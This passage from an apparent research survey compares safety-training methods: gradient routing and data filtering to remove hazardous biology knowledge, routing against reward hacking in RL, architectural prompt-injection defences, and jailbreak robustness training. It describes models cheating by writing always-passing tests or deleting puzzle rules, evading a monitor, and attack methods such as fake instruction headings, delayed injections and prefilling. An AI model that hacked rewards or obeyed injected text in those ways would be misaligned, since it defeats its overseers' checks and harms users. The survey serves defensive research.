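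Researchers have tested steering for the same weakness, but less thoroughly. Users can't type a steering vector, so repeating the inoculation prompt has no exact equivalent. Grant and colleagues found that most of the malice left after either defence disappeared when they tested the model with a system prompt not used in training, so the malice that remained after steering was also partly tied to the training context.

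Riché and colleagues searched for prompts that bring back the unwanted trait without asking for it. In their three main setups, inoculation prompting created several such triggers and the basic inoculation adapter created none. They also ran the search on steering and CAFT but describe the conclusions only as "similar", so it is unclear whether steering behaves more like inoculation prompting or the adapter. Their automated search for further triggers did not include steering or CAFT.

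## Can training confine a capability to parameters that can be removed?

With gradient routing, a model learns unwanted material mainly in a chosen part of the network, which the developer then deletes. Steering and inoculation, by contrast, are meant to keep the model from learning an unwanted trait. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and used it, among other things, to remove hazardous knowledge. The main alternative, filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data, changes only the data.

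### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, every example can update every weight. Gradient routing leaves the model's outputs alone and changes only the gradients. The developer labels the data and gives each label a mask, usually 1 where the example may train the network and 0 where it may not. At a masked layer, the code replaces the activations a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where m is the mask and stop is a function that returns its input unchanged but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask has no effect on what the model computes.

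Cloud and colleagues removed a capability in three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: pretrain the model from scratch. On unwanted text, reduce or stop the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that mostly the new ones learn.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of hazardous-biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion at first harmed general performance too.

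The team then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and 20 steps on two hazardous-biology examples. After this retraining, the loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on the hazardous-biology set, but only 0.032 higher on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the first figure only to 0.171, so the model had lost more than those words. The effect was still modest, since a rise of 0.182 means the model gave the right token about 17% less probability on average. The relearning attack was also very small.

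Routing 20 tokens can affect a whole subject through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once part of a network predicts some biology text well, it also helps predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In a 303-million-parameter model, the team routed the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Absorption is the main argument for routing text instead of filtering it, because a filter has no effect on text that it misses.

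### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their largest model, this was one attention head out of 32 and 64 feed-forward neurons out of 4,096. The label on each piece of text determines which parameters it can update:

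| Label | Removable parameters | Kept parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Updated | Not updated, because the program sets their gradients to zero |
| Unlabelled | Updated | Updated |
| Safe | Not updated, because the program switches them off | Updated |

After training, the developer ablates the removable parameters by setting them to zero. Training on the safe text prepares the kept parameters to work without them.

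Suppose an encyclopedia article about a flu outbreak explains how the virus's genes mutate, but a classifier files it under medicine instead of biology. With the correct label, the article would have updated only the removable parameters, and ablating them would have erased what the model learned from it. Instead, training treats it as unlabelled text, so it updates the other parameters too. If the removable parameters already store knowledge about genes from earlier biology articles, they should absorb much of what the model learns from this one, and ablation removes that share.

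The outcome is worse if the article is in the safe set. The removable parameters are then off, so everything the model learns from the article goes into the kept parameters and remains after removal. In their Wikipedia experiment, the team treated a random 10% of the articles not classed as biology as safe and left the other 90% unlabelled, so the safe set probably included a few mislabelled articles.

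Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After ablation, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But the safe set contained only English, so the test didn't measure leakage from Spanish stories mislabelled as safe.

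The original form of routing leaks more because it masks the gradients of activations instead of parameters. For example, suppose a kept neuron has an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the gradient at the layer's output is 0.5. The gradient on the outgoing weight is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the gradient that flows back through the neuron is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. An activation mask sets the 1.5 to zero, which protects the weights that feed the neuron, but the outgoing weight still has a gradient of 1 and so is updated on the harmful text.

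The activation mask also blocks a signal that earlier layers need. Selective gradient masking lets that signal, the 1.5, flow back, so the removable parameters in earlier layers receive correct gradients. It then discards the gradients of all kept parameters, including the outgoing weight. The original form of routing slowed learning much more. On Wikipedia, a model trained with it finished at about the level that a model trained on filtered text reached after 20% of its training.

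### Filtering out the text instead

The main evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list. It keeps documents with fewer than two matches, and a small classifier can review the rest. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The stricter version skipped the review and dropped every document with at least two matches, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

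O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text over 10,000 steps. These models resisted relearning the material more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' score on hazardous biology.

Removing knowledge from a model does not stop an attacker who can supply that knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them resist this, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to have the same weakness, since it also removes knowledge.

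Filtering may also work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn precise scientific facts only from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

### Which method does better?

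Cloud and colleagues compared filtering with routing on a 28-million-parameter model. When they had labelled all the unwanted stories, filtering made the model more resistant to relearning them than routing did. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the unwanted capability, but the model got worse at the other stories.

Large pretraining datasets usually have missing labels. A filter can compensate by removing more text, but this also removes useful material. According to Shilov and colleagues, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

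Their own comparison used 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. A weak filter dropped the articles classed as biology, and a strict filter also dropped those classed as medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. In the first three rows of the table, the team converted each model's loss into computing power. A value of 7% means ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 7% less computation, and a negative value means the model did better than one trained on everything.

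| Measure | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (higher is better) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment (lower is better) | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge (lower is better) | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Biology text needed to relearn | 85 million tokens | 92 million tokens | 92 million tokens |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It was less efficient on general knowledge, because the filtered models used the computation saved by skipping biology to train on other articles. A developer who cares mostly about general ability would therefore choose a filter, but concern about mislabelled text is a reason to use masking and accept its lower efficiency.

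All three resisted relearning far better than the unlearning method RMU, which took only 13 million tokens to reverse. Some of masking's resistance came from the masked model's weaker general knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues compared that model with filtered models stopped early at a similar general loss, it resisted about as well as the weakly filtered one. These token counts aren't comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues trained much larger models and measured accuracy on questions instead of loss.

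Filtering is also improving. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It reports that this gives a better trade-off than document filtering, becomes more effective with scale and works well with imperfect labels. The comparisons above used filters that drop whole stories or articles, so they may understate what filtering can do.

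### One training run, several models

Filtering the training data produces one model without the filtered knowledge, and a developer who also wants a version with it has to train that version separately. With routing, the developer can keep the removable parameters for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and delete them for everyone else.

Neither version is guaranteed to work well, however. In the default setup of selective gradient masking, the model was poor at biology even before ablation. Ordinary training would have reached the same biology loss with 85% less computation. Letting biology text update some of the shared parameters reduced this figure to 30%, but ablation then removed less of the model's biology ability. The figure after ablation was 88%, compared with 99% in the default setup.

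*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for confining capabilities to removable modules and uses it to train models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each layer has a large core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialised code. Virology text always updates the virology module but updates the core in only half of the batches. In a fifth of the general-text batches, the training program also switches on one random module, so that the core works with or without it.

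The team measured a model's knowledge by how far into training an ordinary model reached the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model's loss equals that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. At 800 million parameters, one routed run closely matched five models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the computation. The model still performed well on retained subjects when the team switched on several modules together, so the four modules can give 16 versions of the model.

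Routing had a clear advantage when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in a 400-million-parameter experiment. With all modules deleted, the routed model's ratio on the unwanted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, routing was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. They attribute the advantage to absorption but did not test that explanation directly.

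A simpler method did as well as routing when every label was correct. The team trained a core model on filtered text, froze it and added a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. Like routing, this takes the computation of a single run, but it needs no masks. The adapters generally interfered with one another when several were active, and with half of the labels missing they did no better than filtering. The reasons to choose routing over filtering plus LoRA are therefore imperfect labels and the need to combine subjects. The experiment may also have favoured LoRA, because each subject had little text.

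The pattern held in larger models, which lost more of the removed subjects relative to ordinary training, with both filtering and routing. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, with only one run per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter routed model also retained more virology than the trend predicted, because the team had changed how gradients from small batches are added up without adjusting another setting. The relearning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, and none of the models had chat training or RL. It is still unclear whether the trend continues at frontier scale.

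All of these methods require the developer to choose the subjects before pretraining starts. With routing, unlike filtering, the developer must also fix the size of the removable part and the rules for updating it by then. If a new kind of dangerous knowledge becomes a concern later, no module exists for it, and the developer has to retrain or use weaker unlearning methods.

### Routing after pretraining

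A developer can also wait until post-training to apply routing if the model would learn the unwanted behaviour there. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking, in what they believe are the largest experiments with the method so far. They freeze the pretrained model and add two adapters, one to keep and one to remove. A monitor checks responses for hacks. Flagged responses update only the removable adapter, with the gradient doubled, and all other responses update both. After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

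The usual alternative is to lower the reward for flagged responses, which can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Here the monitor never changes the reward, so evading it doesn't earn the model a higher reward.

Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each once, and return both a solution and code to test it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the rule about using each number once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the first kind of cheating. When flagged responses received a lower reward, the model stopped writing tests that always pass but deleted the rule in about 26% of its responses.

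With routing, the complete model wrote empty tests in up to 38% of its responses during training, but almost all cheating disappeared after the team deleted the adapter. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the final model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When the team trained both adapters on every response and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so removing the cheating depended on routing. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

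The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of AI systems doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and the team labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the routed model never did so on 99 test tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. This may be because removing bad examples doesn't take away a tendency the model already has. Without the prompt, most methods had low hacking rates and routing had no clear advantage. The team did only one training run per method. Developers also may not want a model that ignores an explicit instruction.

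These results don't settle whether absorption is real. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text updated the removable parameters much more strongly than English text did. Ward and colleagues did not see such a clear separation in their small-scale tests, and they offer two other explanations for their results. In RL, when a model already earns its reward through hacks the monitor can see, training pushes it less to discover hidden ones. The removable adapter may also work like an inoculation prompt, so that the kept adapter learns less from hidden hacks. If so, routing will fail when the hacks that the monitor catches have little in common with the ones it misses.

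## What can a changed architecture do that examples cannot?

Gradient routing changes how a model learns, but an ordinary network remains once the developer deletes the unwanted part. A model with a changed architecture, by contrast, needs the new component every time it runs. Researchers have used changed architectures mainly against prompt injection.

A chat model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as a single sequence of tokens. The word "send" has the same embedding whether the user typed it or an attacker hid it in an email, so the model has to work out from context which text to obey and which only to process. Developers often mark the boundary with special tokens or headings, but attackers can imitate these, for example by adding a fake answer and then a fake heading for a new instruction. The application around the model usually has a reliable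 record of where each piece of text came from, and several new designs feed that record into the network.

### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each word one representation as an instruction and another as data:

1. The application labels each piece of input. In an email assistant, the user's request is an instruction and every email is data.
2. Alongside the tokens, the program makes a second list of the same length, with 0 for each instruction token and 1 for each data token.
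3. The model looks up every token's embedding as usual, then rotates those of the data tokens by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time. The vector (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) becomes (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).
4. The layers process all the tokens together. The developer fine-tunes the model on ordinary tasks so that it learns to use the difference.

The data version of a word's embedding is the same vector rotated by 90 degrees. For example, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). Both have length 5, and their dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so they are at right angles. The rotation also preserves the angles between different words' embeddings, so the model can reuse much of what it learned about those words in pretraining. It adds no trainable parameters.

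The team tested six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained three versions of each on the same 51,800 examples, none of which contained an attack. The standard version had special tokens and a prompt to mark the boundary, another had learned role vectors, and the third was ASIDE. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction only in the first case. Utility is how often the model carried out instructions in the same test. Four of the models gave these results:

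| Model | Separation, standard | Separation, role vectors | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, standard | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

The other two models also separated instructions from data better with ASIDE, but utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% on Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, the ASIDE version of every model scored within three points of the standard version.

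ASIDE also made prompt injection attacks succeed less often, without training on attacks. Averaged over the six models, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for instructions hidden in text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for those hidden in code. Results on a third test, where the attacker tries to make the model print a particular word, depended heavily on the model. The success rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% on Mistral but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1.

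At least part of this protection comes from the rotation itself. When Zverev and colleagues used instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings for the injected text, an ASIDE model followed the injection almost twice as often.

### Learned role vectors

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) introduced role vectors, an alternative to ASIDE. The model learns one vector for each of four levels of authority and adds it to the embedding of every token at that level. For example, a role vector of (0.1, 0.2) changes a token embedding of (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.2). Zverev and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer with either role vectors or ASIDE. In deeper layers, the advantage of role vectors over the standard model mostly disappeared, while ASIDE's remained. But *Semantic Overlays* (2026) points out that role vectors beat ASIDE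 with Qwen3 on direct injection, where the user is the attacker.

Later designs try to keep the signal strong. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds a role vector at every layer. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) also changes attention, adding to each attention score a learned number that depends on the origins of the two tokens. This number sharply reduces the weight that the model's own tokens give to external text.

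Zhang and colleagues argue that labels alone are not enough because the model has to learn what they mean, so they train it first on the meaning of the labels and then on examples of injections. They report an attack success rate near zero on four datasets, but this result combines the effects of the architecture and the training examples.

### Teaching the boundary with examples

The alternatives do not change the network's architecture. Instruction-hierarchy training, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes a model on examples that teach it to prioritize instructions from trusted sources. SecAlign uses DPO to train the model on preference pairs. Each prompt contains a user's instruction and data with an injected instruction. The preferred answer follows the user's instruction, and the rejected answer follows the injected one.

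SecAlign is almost a data-only method. Its current version, like *SecPO*, adds a role for untrusted text to the chat template, and the application has to put documents in that role. The network needs no new component.

The most informative comparison is recent. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, trained a new architectural defence and SecAlign on the same preference pairs, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Their design gives each attention head a set of gates. The weight that a head gives to token j is proportional to

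g · exp(sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the usual attention score and g is a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's label. If a trusted and an untrusted token have equal scores, the head normally gives them equal weight. With gates of 0.9 and 0.1, the split becomes 90% to 10%. Training changes only the gates, which are 18,432 numbers, while SecAlign trains 38 million.

The team also adapted ASIDE to this model. The version in the table was trained on ordinary instructions, though they also tried SecAlign's data. AgentDojo tests agents on everyday tasks such as paying a bill. The adaptive attacker is a language model trained with RL to write successful injections.

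| Measure | No added defence | SecAlign | ASIDE | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 66.3% | 60.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| AgentDojo ASR | 23.8% | 2.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| ASR of the strongest adaptive attacker | 97% | 85% | – | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro, with five worked examples in the prompt | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |

GPT-OSS-20B had already received instruction-hierarchy training, so the first column shows how vulnerable that left it. SecAlign and the gates do about equally well against AgentDojo's fixed attack, and the gates do better only when the attacker adapts. Even then, they mostly slow the attacker down. An attacker with access to the weights could still succeed half the time, but needed about three times as much computation.

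ASIDE's attack success rate of zero is weak evidence of security, because the model had almost stopped using tools. A control experiment showed that the rotation was the cause. After LoRA training on ordinary instructions, the model completed 64.2% of AgentDojo tasks without the rotation and 8.4% with it. In the separation test, the rotation also reduced the rate at which the model followed injected instructions from 80.0% to 2.1%, but almost a quarter of its outputs with the rotation were empty or hit the length limit.

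In 79 of the 95 tasks, the ASIDE model in the table never received a tool's output, so there was no external text to rotate. The damage therefore probably came from how the weights adapted to the rotation in training. Zverev and colleagues designed ASIDE for single exchanges and tested it on base models, and GPT-OSS-20B was a much harder case.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the published SecAlign model solved only 2.0% of grade-school mathematics problems when the prompt included one worked example, compared with 93.7% for the original model and 93.2% for the model with gates. SecAlign often answered the worked example instead of the real question. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to narrow training data, which taught SecAlign a shortcut that the gates were too limited to learn. They accept that more varied data might fix the problem. More training on the same data probably won't, since *RAISED*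 (2026) found that extending SecAlign's training on Google's Gemma mainly made the model less useful.

The gates also have drawbacks. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, they reduced the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. In an email test, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11.0% of injections without gates and 3.1% with them, so users would get fewer warnings.

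### Why a label does not guarantee obedience

A model can represent a token's source perfectly and still follow an injected instruction. In ASIDE, a classifier could always identify data tokens at the first layer, yet some attacks succeeded. The later layers still have to learn how to use that information.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can make this certain while trusted and untrusted text pass through the same network. Part of their proof concerns how well anything can recover a token's source from its representation. The lowest possible error is

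½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted representations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. A TV of 0.98 leaves an error of 1%. This part has less force against ASIDE, which makes the sources easy to tell apart. But Pant and colleagues also show that attention carries untrusted content into the same calculations that decide whether to call a tool, and this is still true of ASIDE. Their result rules out a guarantee and doesn't imply that attacks will be common.

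The proof doesn't apply to designs that use separate encoders, attention masks that completely block untrusted text from certain calculations, or a program outside the model that authorises actions. It still applies to learned gates, because they never close completely. Blocking too much untrusted text also makes an agent less able to do its tasks, because it has to read a document to work with it. When Shilov and colleagues reduced attention to untrusted text equally in every head, the strongest setting brought the attack success rate below 0.4%, but GPT-OSS-20B completed only 2.7% of AgentDyn tasks under attack.

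Some attacks need no instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that false data can corrupt the details an agent passes to a tool. For example, a forged bill with the attacker's account number could redirect a payment even if the model treats the whole bill as data.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested delayed injections, which tell the model to act only when the user later says something harmless, such as "thanks". SecAlign stopped every immediate injection, but 11.8% of the delayed ones succeeded on the next turn, when the instruction was already part of the conversation history. An architectural label could help if the application preserved it from turn to turn. However, Shilov and colleagues' design treats everything the model writes as trusted, so an instruction that the model copies into its own reply would lose its label.

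### Building concepts into the model

An architecture can also make a model's concepts visible and adjustable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. A module after the last layer splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. Each token's logit is a linear function of their sum, so the three contributions add up exactly to the logit. A logit of 5 might consist of 3 from labelled concepts, 1.5 from unlabelled ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

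The supervision comes from a separate model, which labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens of text, passage by passage, from a list of 33,732 concepts. Nearly all of these describe subject matter, about 80 describe tone, and only eight relate to alignment. Because a label applies to a whole passage, training combines the model's predictions pₜ for the individual tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

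1 − Π(1 − pₜ)

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 combine to give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A cross-entropy loss compares this result with the label. Further losses train the unlabelled concepts to represent what the labelled concepts miss, without duplicating them.

A developer can use a concept's vector to steer Steerling at inference time. To suppress a concept, the developer also lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept makes more likely. Steerling's concept vectors are parameters that the model already uses to make its predictions, whereas researchers have to estimate persona vectors from a finished model's answers.

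The module accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling's average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of those of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison can't separate the module's effect from that of less training, so Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computation. The module seemed to reduce performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. They caution that the fixed list of concepts takes up a disproportionate share of the smallest models, which probably makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

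The exact sum explains only the final step, not how the earlier layers determine which concepts are activated. A concept's name can also be incomplete, since a vector labelled "sports" might carry information about gender as well. The paper's four interpretability measures cover whether the model detects the right concepts, keeps them distinct and relies on them, but none measures whether suppressing a harmful concept would withstand a jailbreak.

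### Changes that outlast the training run

A changed loss is used only during training. After circuit breaking, for example, a developer can merge the adapters into the weights and run the model with standard software. But with ASIDE or attention gates, the serving software has to label every token each time the model runs.

Deciding what to label as trusted can take judgement. In a test with web pages, Shilov and colleagues treated fixed buttons as trusted, and post titles, comments and links as untrusted because users can write them. If an application mistakenly labels everything as trusted, Llama-3.3-70B with gates behaves exactly like the undefended model.

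Every later model also has to keep the changed architecture. Fine-tuning an ASIDE model requires labelled inputs, and those labels are useless for a successor without the rotation. Attention gates don't work directly with linear attention, a design that takes less compute and doesn't calculate a separate weight for each pair of tokens. Steerling's successors would need concept labels on their pretraining text. By contrast, engineering work aside, a developer who changes architecture can reuse SecAlign's preference pairs, provided the new chat template still has a role for untrusted text.

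## Does access to internals buy robustness that training on text cannot match?

Researchers have run few direct comparisons, and the results are mixed. For failures that a developer can illustrate with examples, such as sycophancy and common jailbreaks, text training has done better about as often as internals-based training. The case for internals-based training is stronger when the developer knows what the bad behaviour looks like but not which inputs cause it.

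### What a fair test needs

A fair test trains two copies of one model on the same data, with the same amount of computation, and changes only how much access the training method has to the model's internals. The copies need the same starting point because a model that starts out safer will probably finish safer. They need the same data because better examples can make a worse method look good. They need equal computation because a team that spends nine times as much on one method could have used the extra to train the other on more text.

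Representation rerouting and ordinary SFT can't always be compared on identical training examples, because rerouting trains on harmful answers that SFT would teach the model to write. The closest equivalent is to give both methods the same prompts, refusals and harmful answers and let each use them differently.

Researchers also have to tune both methods with equal care and compare them when they refuse harmless requests at similar rates. For example, RepBend's low attack success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B was weak evidence of robustness because the model also refused every harmless prompt.

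### Early comparisons with adversarial training

The early comparisons used R2D2, a form of adversarial training on text. R2D2 repeatedly runs the GCG attack to find strings that make the model comply, then trains the model to refuse despite them. Zou and colleagues compared an existing R2D2 version of Mistral-7B with their own rerouted version.

| Test on Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|
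| ASR, GCG | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| ASR, translated requests | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| ASR, PAIR | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| ASR, prefilling | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average ASR, ten settings | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.00 | 7.53 |

R2D2 did better than rerouting on the attack it had trained on and on translated requests, but worse on most of the others. The comparison isn't fair, because the R2D2 model was an SFT-only version of Mistral, while rerouting began with Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, and the data differed too. The result suggests that training against one attack protects poorly against others, which is a narrower conclusion than that training on text protects poorly.

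Sheshadri and colleagues ran R2D2 themselves on Llama-2-7B-Chat so that it and latent adversarial training (LAT) started from the same model. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while LAT took 9 times as many. LAT still matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. This is a strong argument against searching for attack strings during training, but the more relevant baseline for most developers is plain refusal training, which the team compared with LAT on Llama-3-8B.

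| Measure on Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| ASR, prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| ASR, AutoPrompt (a search for attack strings) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| ASR, many-shot prompts with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
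| Relative computation | – | 1 | 9 |

Refusal training cut the average ASR across the six rows from 19.6% to 6.0%, and LAT cut it further to 1.8%. Refusal training thus accounted for about three-quarters of the total reduction. LAT helped most against PAIR, where refusal training alone had made the model more vulnerable. But LAT lowered the MMLU score from 0.639 to 0.613, while refusal training left it unchanged.

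Both versions started from the same model and used the same kinds of prompts and answers, so the comparison is unfair mainly because of the ninefold difference in computation. A developer could have used the extra computation to train on more varied prompts, or on recovery examples, which target prefilling directly. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate the levels of access. The refusal baseline was not a data-only method, because it included a loss term that pushed the model away from harmful answers. The LAT version perturbed the input embeddings as well as deeper layers, so the table can't show how much the deeper layers contributed.

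### One idea applied to text and to activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to a fair test. Consistency training teaches a model to ignore misleading additions to a prompt, such as a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak. It uses pairs of prompts, one clean and one wrapped in such an addition. The model already behaves well on the clean prompt, so its behaviour there can serve as the target for the wrapped one.

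The text version, called bias-augmented consistency training, is ordinary SFT. The original model answers the clean prompt, and training minimises

−log π(y | wrapped prompt)

where y is that answer. The activation version minimises

average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h is the current model's activations and h₀ the original model's.

For example, a clean prompt asks which planet is the largest, and the wrapped prompt asks the same question after saying that the user thinks it is Saturn. The text version trains the model to answer "Jupiter" to both. The activation version doesn't use the answer, and instead trains the model's activations on the wrapped question to match those on the clean one. The loss covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable.

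Irpan and colleagues used the same starting models and prompt pairs for both versions, and searched for the best learning rate for each one. They tested four of Google's open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. For sycophancy, they measured how often the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion on MMLU questions.

| Model | Resists sycophancy, original | Text version | Activation version | MMLU, text version | MMLU, activation version |
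|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The two versions were never more than three points apart on sycophancy, and neither was consistently better. On jailbreaks, the text version did better on all five models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on jailbroken requests from ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that each model answered.

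| Model | ASR, original | ASR, text version | ASR, activation version | Harmless answered, original | Text version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% | 98.1% | 92.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100.0% |
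| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The text version also refused more harmless prompts, especially on Gemini. Some of its other settings on Gemini were less strict and less safe, so part of its lead there comes from a general tendency to refuse. The lead is more convincing on the two Gemma 2 models, where the versions answered similar shares of harmless prompts. The harmless test had only 105 prompts, so small differences are unreliable.

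Irpan and colleagues write that they were wrong to expect the activation version to be either too hard to train or far more effective. In an early experiment, they copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B at every layer while it read the wrapped prompts. The model resisted sycophancy 86% of the time, which suggested that the activations were a good training target. When they trained the model to produce such activations by itself, it resisted only 64% of the time. The gap suggests that a good internal target isn't enough if training can't get the model to match it.

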